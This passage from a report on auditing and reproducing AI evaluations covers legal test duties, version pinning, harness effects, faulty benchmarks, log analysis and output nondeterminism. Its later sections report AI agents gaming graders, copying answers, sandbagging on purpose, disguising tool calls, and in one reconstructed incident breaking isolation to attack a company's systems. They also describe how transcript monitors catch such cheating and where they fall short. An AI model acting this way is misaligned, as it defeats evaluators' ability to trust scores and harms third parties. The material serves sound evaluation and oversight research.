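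The AI Act also allows the Commission to run its own tests, so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers submit. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

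This power would let an expert with the developer's exercises and configuration rerun the hacking test, then try new exercises or a better prompt. But Article 92 doesn't provide for routine spot checks of reported scores. The AI Office may use the power to assess compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The second ground is broad enough that the office could perhaps use it to justify a regular testing programme, though a developer might challenge a test for which the office could give no specific reason.

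The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early October. It is too early to tell whether it will mostly repeat developers' tests, rely on developers' reports or design its own tests. Its choice matters most for the "similarly safe" models that the Code exempts from independent external evaluation, because an Article 92 evaluation may be the only outside test of them that a developer can't refuse.

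### What the official guidance covers

The laws leave most of the practical detail to technical guidance. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. It recommends practices but doesn't prescribe a particular set of tests. Even a final version would be voluntary, because NIST can't fine developers for ignoring it.

The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 is also voluntary, although the network's members are governments. Its scope is narrower than a regulator might expect. It excludes agentic tests, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, and propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It also excludes red-teaming, in which people or other models search for ways to make a model misbehave.

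These exclusions remove some of the tests that matter most for safety. The guidance covers a question about how computer viruses spread if software can present it and grade the answer. It doesn't cover the hacking exercise, which is an agentic test, and it wouldn't cover a test of whether a model deceives its users when nobody has asked it to. Much of the advice would probably help with agentic tests too, but a developer couldn't cite it as official approval of its method for running them, and a regulator couldn't use it as a ready-made standard.

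The narrow scope is defensible because agreeing on how to run a fixed set of questions is much easier than agreeing on how to repeat a week of red-teaming, and ten members can publish sooner if they leave out the hardest cases. But regulators may come to prefer tests that have official guidance, even when they would learn more about the danger from an agentic test.

Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal force indirectly. New York's amended law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A developer whose framework commits it to NIST's practices must follow them, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. In Europe, the Commission could treat the same guidance as evidence of the state of the art under Article 55. Neither law mentions these two documents, so they gain legal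 force only if a developer or the Commission takes one of these steps.

| Text | Duty | Who holds the records | Retention period | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Record tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | Developer | Public availability plus five years | None; vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Same | Developer | Deployment plus five years | None; replaced in March 2026 |
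| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results | Developer | Five years, for redacted information only | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Publish summaries of risk assessments and results | Developer | Five years, for redacted information only | Binding since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual audit of compliance with the framework rules | Developer, with access for the auditor | Audit duty, not a retention duty | Binding; audits from 1 January 2028 |
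| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols; document adversarial tests | Developer | None in the article | Binding; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Make evaluations reproducible; supply random samples of outputs | Developer, with reports and samples sent to the AI Office | At least ten years after the model goes on the market, for documentation | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance with Article 55 |
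| NIST AI 800-2 and the International Network's guidance | Follow recommended practices for automated tests | Whoever runs the test | No legal minimum | Voluntary |

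## How versions and settings are fixed

To reproduce a score, an outsider has to know the exact conditions of the original run. For an agentic test such as the hacking exercises, a developer has to keep at least eleven components fixed.

| Component | What to pin | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The exact text and files of every exercise | An easier exercise replaces a harder one, and the score rises |
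| Test code | The commit hash | A bug fix changes the score, and nobody knows which runs came before it |
| Evaluation framework | The release number | A new release retries crashed commands that the old one counted as failures |
| Software packages | The version of each package | A package update breaks code that used to run |
| Container image | The image's digest | A rebuilt image contains a security patch that closes the hole the exercise depends on |
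| Scaffold | Prompts, tools and what the model can remember between steps | The model forgets its earlier findings in one evaluator's run but not in another's |
| Model and provider | A dated snapshot and the company that hosts it | The developer updates the model, or the host serves a compressed copy |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature and reasoning effort | One tester lets the model think for much longer than another does |
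| Limits | Tokens, messages, time, processor and memory | The model runs out of time on a slow machine |
| Scoring rule | Attempts allowed, and how partial answers and crashes count | One tester counts the best of three attempts and another only the first |
| Judge | The judge model's snapshot and instructions | A stricter judge lowers every score |

A commit hash is an identifier that version-control software calculates from the saved state of the code, so any change to the code changes the hash. A digest identifies a container image in the same way. The image is a packaged copy of the operating system and programs from which the sandbox starts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to document whether the model's safeguards were on, because refusals lower the score.

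Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the methodology page for a test of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much detail it takes to fix a test's settings. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the whole prompt and lists exact versions of eight software packages. It sets a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens and forces the model to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The hardware is less precisely specified. The model's code may run for 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025", so a calculation that takes 29 seconds on one machine could take 31 on another and fail.

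Hardware affects scores on agentic tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found a 6-percentage-point gap in scores between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The top models' scores on such tests sometimes differ by less than that.

Testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (the setting that controls randomness), which makes it hard to explain why their results differ. In October 2024 a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out with a claimed accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the same questions 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It believed that different settings explained the gap but couldn't tell which ones. Naming the test doesn't identify the settings, because four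 popular software libraries present GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, according to The Decoder.

Evaluators can't control every setting. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools used for Terminal-Bench adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways the evaluator can't see or correct. The evaluator can still pin the tool's version and report the score for that combination of model and tool.

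A shared framework removes some of these differences. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect partly because converting its tests for partners had been "quite painful", according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. It also expected the move to introduce new bugs. An auditor should probably treat a converted test as a new one until both versions give similar scores on the same model.

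### How Inspect Evals numbers its tests

Pinning fixes a test's version for one comparison, but maintainers keep improving their tests. Readers then need to know whether an improvement affects the scores. Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for the Inspect framework, labels each test with a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* calls this the N-X scheme.

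The number N goes up when a change could make the same model's results non-comparable, for example a new prompt, a different scoring rule or a bug fix that affects results. The letter X advances when only the way of calling the test changes. For example, if the maintainers rename a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens", old commands stop working, but the exercises and the scoring stay the same. A new test starts at 1-A and neither part goes backwards, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but never 2-A. An auditor can compare a score on 3-B with a developer's score on 3-A, but can't safely compare it with a score on 2-A.

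Ordinary software numbering is less helpful here. Under semantic versioning, which the International Network gives as an example, v1.0.0 becomes v2.0.0 after a significant redesign but only v1.0.1 after a bug fix. Correcting one line in a scorer could raise a score from 12 to 31 and still count as a bug fix. The Inspect Evals software package itself uses semantic versioning, and its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* puts scorer fixes under the last digit. A tester who installs what looks like a trivial update can therefore get a test with a new N.

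Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-bench, which enters models in data-science competitions. On 26 February 2026 the maintainers moved the test from 3-A to 4-B. The number had to change because they had raised the time limit to six minutes per competition, and a model with more time may produce better entries. They also let testers choose the processor and memory, which is presumably why the letter changed.

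In the example, a tester runs GPT-4o on 3-A, and 90.9% of its entries are valid. She then upgrades the software, runs the newer GPT-5 and gets 95.5%. The score may be higher because GPT-5 is the better model or only because it had more time. The documentation calls these scores illustrative, so they aren't evidence about either model.

The tester has two remedies:

- She can retest the old model on the new version. In the example, GPT-4o then gets 92.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5.
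- She can test the new model on the old version. GPT-5 then gets 94.0%, and the gap is 3.1 points.

With real scores, she should treat any of these gaps as noise. The standard errors are between 4 and 7 points, and the documentation advises testers to ignore differences within about two standard errors.

Retesting old models lets everyone use the improved test, but it can be expensive, and it is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Running the new model on the old version avoids both problems but brings back whatever faults the maintainers have since fixed. To get the old version, the tester finds the commit that introduced 4-B, installs the code from just before it, and checks that the software reports 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* gives the commands.

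Old code may also need data that is no longer available. The maintainers had issued 3-A only a week earlier, to skip a competition about whales that had become unavailable. Anyone who reinstalls the version before 3-A may find that it needs the missing files. A regulator rerunning a test years later therefore needs its own copies of the data and container images as well as the version numbers.

Two runs with the same N can still differ. Version 4-B lets each tester choose the processor and memory, and changing such resources shifted scores by several points in Anthropic's experiments. The scheme also depends on the maintainers noticing when a change affects scores. N identifies only the test, so the evaluation log has to record the rest of the configuration.

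### One model with two scores on the same day

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different settings. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Evaluators of dangerous skills face the same choice of settings, although ARC-AGI-3 isn't itself a safety test.

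The scores came from different harnesses, or scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

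OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it.

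The two scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness, so the gap at equal effort was even wider. At "low", it scored 17.5% on the Standard harness and 98.0% on the adapter. A report that named only the model and the test could have accurately given any of these scores.

Journalists have mixed up scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's lead was still large but much smaller than the comparison suggested. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication, including Sol's score on ExploitBench,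 which went from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

Suppose a model solves 12 of the 100 hacking exercises with a minimal scaffold and 31 with the developer's own, and the legal limit is 20. Both scores could be reproducible. The higher score is a better measure of the danger, because an attacker can use whatever scaffold works best, while the minimal scaffold makes it easier to compare companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with clear labels, and a regulator could require the same. Even the developer's scaffold may not bring out everything a model can do. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a scaffold built by the chip company Nvidia.

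### When a pinned test turns out to be wrong

A test whose version is fixed keeps any mistakes it contains. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model writes a fix and passes if automatic checks accept it. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and the ones found faulty had been removed.

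Many faults remained, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required one particular way of writing the solution. One check required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that wasn't in the description.

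OpenAI audited only the problems where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a detail that the problem description didn't require but that appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

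OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

Epoch AI had a similar experience with FrontierMath. At one point it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

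The corrections raised all scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after it. The two figures come from different reports and have wide margins of error, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. But if the law had set a limit of 50%, the same model would have scored below it before the correction and above it afterward.

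Checks that reject correct answers are especially harmful on a test of dangerous skills because they make a model look safer than it is. If the regulator corrects the test, it can no longer compare new scores with old ones, but if it leaves the test alone, its official record contains scores it knows to be wrong, and companies may go on releasing models because of them. Epoch corrected its test, kept the first version available and retested a selection of notable models on the new one.

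### A rule for corrections

No AI regulator appears to have published a rule for this situation, but benchmark makers have set some precedents. Terminal-Bench issues its corrections as numbered versions, and its version 4.0 repaired faulty tasks and adjusted the limits on time, processor and memory. A regulator could adopt a rule along these lines:

1. Every official score names the version of the test and the full configuration. Nobody alters a published version or deletes a score that came from it.
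2. When someone reports an error, experts independent of the developer check it. Until they finish, the regulator marks the affected scores as under review.
3. If the error could change any score, the regulator issues a corrected version with a new number. It keeps a working copy of the old one.
4. For six months, the regulator runs both versions on new models. It also retests older models whose scores were close to a legal limit or could cross it after the correction.
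5. The regulator decides what limit applies to the new version. It doesn't punish a developer for relying on the old score in good faith, but the developer must meet any new duties from then on.

Suppose the hacking test has a limit of 20, and a developer's model scored 12. A year later, someone finds that the scorer rejected correct flags if the model put them in quotation marks. The exercises were sound, so the regulator can rescore the saved answers without running the model again. The regulator finds 11 more correct answers, and the record shows 12 on version 1 and 23 on version 2. If the fault had been in the exercises, the model would have had to attempt them again.

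Whether the developer must now add safeguards depends on why the regulator chose 20. If experts had judged that a model able to solve 20 such exercises would be dangerous, the limit should stay at 20. If the regulator set the limit slightly above the scores of models already on the market, it has to retest those models first, since their scores may also have been too low.

Retesting can be expensive. ARC Prize's run of Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, and at that price, running 20 models once each would cost more than $500,000. This is a good reason to retest only those older models whose legal position might change. Developers could also complain that they can't plan for a test that changes every month. The regulator could issue minor corrections together twice a year, but immediately fix any error that might put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

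Somebody also has to look for the errors. On a hacking test, a developer has good reason to check the exercises its model solved, hoping to get some thrown out, but little reason to check those it failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that a model had failed, so it was unlikely to find checks that accept wrong solutions. A regulator would do better to have independent experts check a random sample of all the exercises, regardless of how models scored on them.

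## What the logs record and what outsiders learn from them

A regulator that finds a fault in its scoring software can rescore old answers only if somebody kept them. Outsiders need the evaluation log to find out why a model failed one exercise or whether it earned its pass on another, because a result sheet shows only passes and failures.

### Inside one log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the model receives before it acts, such as the task, the rules, the list of tools and the limits. The test supplies the task, the scaffold adds its own prompt, and the company that provides the model may add instructions. In one evaluation, the test's prompt called for the model to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context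 as possible, and accuracy fell. An auditor who saw only the test's prompt couldn't have explained the low score.

During execution, the model works in a loop. In the hacking exercise, it might write some reasoning and then request a command that lists the programs running on the target. The log should contain the reasoning, the exact command, the output and the time. If the output was "command not found", the evaluator probably forgot to install a tool, and the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill. A run can contain a few of these steps or thousands.

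The outputs are the final answer, the reason the run ended (the model submitted, or it ran out of time or tokens) and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision, because graders make mistakes. If an LLM judge receives only the first half of a long answer and marks it wrong, the model appears to have failed when only the verdict is logged. An auditor who can see the judge's input will notice that half the answer is missing.

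### From a pile of logs to an audit trail

An audit trail has to cover every run, including those that crashed or that the developer abandoned, so the auditor needs a way to spot missing logs. If the software numbers each run as it starts, a missing log leaves a gap in the sequence. The auditor can also compare the logs with the host's usage records. If the logs account for 40 million tokens and the host billed for 440 million, the other 400 million may come from ten missing runs of the same size.

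The developer should label each run as a trial or a final run before starting it. Otherwise, the developer can call any run with an inconvenient result a trial. Timestamps let the auditor put the runs in order and check whether the tests came before the decision to release the model.

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the logs. One solution is a hash, the same kind of identifier used to identify the exact version of the test code. When a run ends, the software calculates a hash of the log, and the developer sends it to an outside organisation that day. The hash doesn't disclose the log's contents. The auditor can recalculate it years later, and the two hashes won't match if even one character of the log has changed. If each hash also covers the one before it, the auditor can detect whether a log has been removed from the middle of the series. Hashes don't help the auditor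 detect a log that was false from the start.

Finally, somebody other than the developer should hold a copy of the records. The retention periods in the laws and the EU Code mostly apply to records the developer holds, and a company can lose its records or go out of business. A regulator or an independent archive could keep an encrypted copy and open it only for an audit. The archive would need strong security because it would attract thieves.

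### How a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI models. They identified seven ways a score can be an inaccurate measure of what a model can do.

| What happened in the run | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model looked up the answer | Too high | Agents found flags for hacking exercises in online blogs |
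| The model took a shortcut | Too high | Agents read a later version of the code they had to fix |
| The model interfered with the scoring | Too high | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Too low | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a high physics score would count against it |
| The environment was broken | Too low | Installing missing software packages raised a hacking score by 10% |
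| The grading was faulty | Too low | Overly strict number ranges understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one test by 17% |
| The model refused | Too low | Evaluators counted refusals as failures |

The largest effect in the paper comes from τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test made by the company Sierra. The model under test plays an airline's agent, and a second model plays the customer. The agent has to look up and change bookings in a database while following a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues used pass^5, the chance that a model completes the same task in all five attempts. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on a single attempt would pass all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

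The researchers ran 13 models and looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where the more capable models did worse. Two LLM judges then read the logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. The average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the original score understated performance by nearly half.

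The two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so removing that half of the test was bound to nearly double the average. Repaired versions of those tasks might be harder or easier than the rest. The automated search also covered only failed runs, so it wasn't designed to find tasks that models had wrongly passed. Still, rerunning the same 50 tasks would only have given about 20.8% again.

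The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but on 13 tasks in which the customer pressed for something the policy didn't allow, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### Seven steps for reading logs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) increasingly supplements pass rates with analysis of what happened in each run, according to its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this analysis. Its worked example uses ten attempts at each of the 40 capture-the-flag exercises in Cybench, a public set.

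1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. Put the logs in a database. They standardised the format and removed empty and incomplete runs.
3. Explore the logs. Scores were unexpectedly low, and in some runs the model had called a necessary step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many others.
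4. Narrow the question. They decided to measure how often models refused.
5. Build a scanner, which is software that looks for a pattern in logs. Theirs was a language model with instructions to sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels. They compared its verdicts with a researcher's on 400 samples.
7. Use the results. They counted refusals for each model, and could then retest the exercises that the models had refused.

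In the sixth step, the scanner matched the researcher's four-way labels 99% of the time. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners may do worse on subtler behaviour. They also advise revalidating the scanner after any change of model.

An auditor should be careful with two parts of this example. Removing incomplete runs makes the analysis tidier, but it could also remove the 30 hacking exercises in which the command tool crashed, so the auditor should count those runs first. During validation, the researchers also widened one category of refusal to include models that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable. That may be fair on Cybench, but on a test with faulty exercises, the same scanner would count a model's correct report of a fault as a refusal.

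### What NIST found in its own logs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as any case in which a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works, even if the model broke no explicit rule and didn't know the solution was unwelcome. CAISI's *Background* page explains that a score loses its validity whenever a solution goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

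The search found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer. GPT-5, for example, downloaded a walkthrough of a Cybench exercise and copied the flag. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, GPT-4o ignored the flaw and flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The model passed because the scoring software checked only whether the server was down.

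Successful cheating was rare on most tests. Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and about the same share of the SWE-bench Verified logs, but in at least 4.8% of the logs for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model it checked tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one exercise, and that none of the guesses succeeded. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

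Even a rate of 4.8% could matter to a regulator, because on a test of 100 exercises it could raise a model's score from 17 to about 22, above a limit of 20. Whether the regulator should ignore those passes depends on what it wants to measure. A model that can crash a server is dangerous, but crashing one doesn't show that the model can exploit a particular flaw. CAISI has since rewritten its instructions to warn models that such an attempt will count as a failure.

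Spot checks would often have missed the cheating. At a cheating rate of 0.3%, the five random logs that the EU's Code of Practice requires would include a case only about 1.5% of the time, and 50 logs would include one about 14% of the time. At a rate of 4.8%, five logs would include one about 22% of the time. CAISI therefore gave every log to three AI reviewers, along with a rubric and the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported only detections that averaged 5 or more (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). People then checked each successful case.

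Outsiders can also learn from logs how two testers' methods differed. CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while others had run it without. The test's documentation didn't specify a setting, and CAISI discovered the difference only by reading logs that other evaluators had posted, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

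In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated.

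| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that a figure of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A figure of 270 hours would mean it could do tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model at this level.

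If a law required extra safeguards above 24 hours, the choice of how to count cheating would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol's point estimate fell above or below the limit. Someone with only the pass/fail results couldn't make that choice, because they couldn't tell which passes involved cheating. The scoring rule therefore has to specify how cheating counts, and the logs have to be detailed enough for an auditor to apply a different rule and see how much the result changes.

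### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside investigators couldn't rerun the event, and they couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) therefore reconstructs the event from records.

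Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

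The records showed that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. Before joining in, some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, which a list of commands would not have shown.

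The investigators also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of ordinary tests could run a similar check by tracing entries in a host's usage records back to the developer's logs.

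For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of an intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 transcripts covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. These additions led the investigators to revise their report substantially.

Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. They had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had disguised, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering might have left no trace. Agents could also have altered the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because by 19 July they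 had gained administrator rights on the system that stored them. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Logs therefore need protection from the model under test as well as from its developer.

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

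OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

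### Why outsiders can't read everything

Developers have some good reasons to restrict access to logs, which can contain trade secrets, personal data or the text of held-out items. Kirgis and colleagues recommend redacting logs and limiting access to independent evaluators. CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks, or at least the configuration and the method of review.

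Redaction works poorly for hazardous content. The log of a successful hacking exercise contains a working attack, and the log of a test on pathogens may contain dangerous instructions. If the developer blacks out those steps, an auditor can no longer tell whether the score is valid. It would be better to let a few vetted people read the full log on secure premises, much as METR's team did at OpenAI.

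Developers often withhold a model's reasoning from outside testers as well, so the testers see only its commands and final answer. A tester could notice that a model failed an easy physics question, but would miss the passage in which it planned to answer incorrectly. Even the raw reasoning may not fully explain why the model acted as it did, particularly if the model recognises that it is taking a test.

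Even someone with full access to the logs may have too much to read. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens. A person would need roughly 100 hours to read two million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words of English. METR's team had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which overlooked a large amount of data on one occasion and invented differences between two datasets on another. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading.

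Automated readers also raise many false alarms. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but flagged 12 sound ones. False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. If 30 out of 10,000 logs contain cheating, a scanner that catches all 30 and wrongly flags 1% of the others will report about 130 logs, roughly 100 of them wrongly. An auditor can check 130 logs by hand if they are short, but shouldn't accuse a developer until somebody has checked them.

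## How closely an outside rerun can match the original

Suppose a developer sends its model 500 dangerous requests and reports that 8% of the answers were harmful. An auditor sends the same 500 requests with the same settings and gets 11%. The developer may have misreported its score, the model may have changed, or the gap may be due to chance. To judge which explanation is likely, the auditor needs to know how much two honest runs can differ.

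### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. When the temperature is set to zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

An outside rerun often doesn't match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a calculator that keeps only three digits gets 1.00 when it adds 0.004 to 1.00, and still gets 1.00 when it adds another 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A model's calculations involve a huge number of such additions. Hosts process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software may add the numbers in a different order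 when the batch size changes. An auditor can therefore get a different answer just because the host is busier.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that these changing batches are the main cause of the variation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rounding alone doesn't fully explain it, because the calculation can give the same result every time for a given batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

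Tiny rounding differences can change a model's output when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model chose "know" over "have" in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run with the same prompt, "have" won by 46.65% to 46.64%. The rest of the two answers can then differ as well. *The Unseen Variable* reports that Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different ones. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 were identical.

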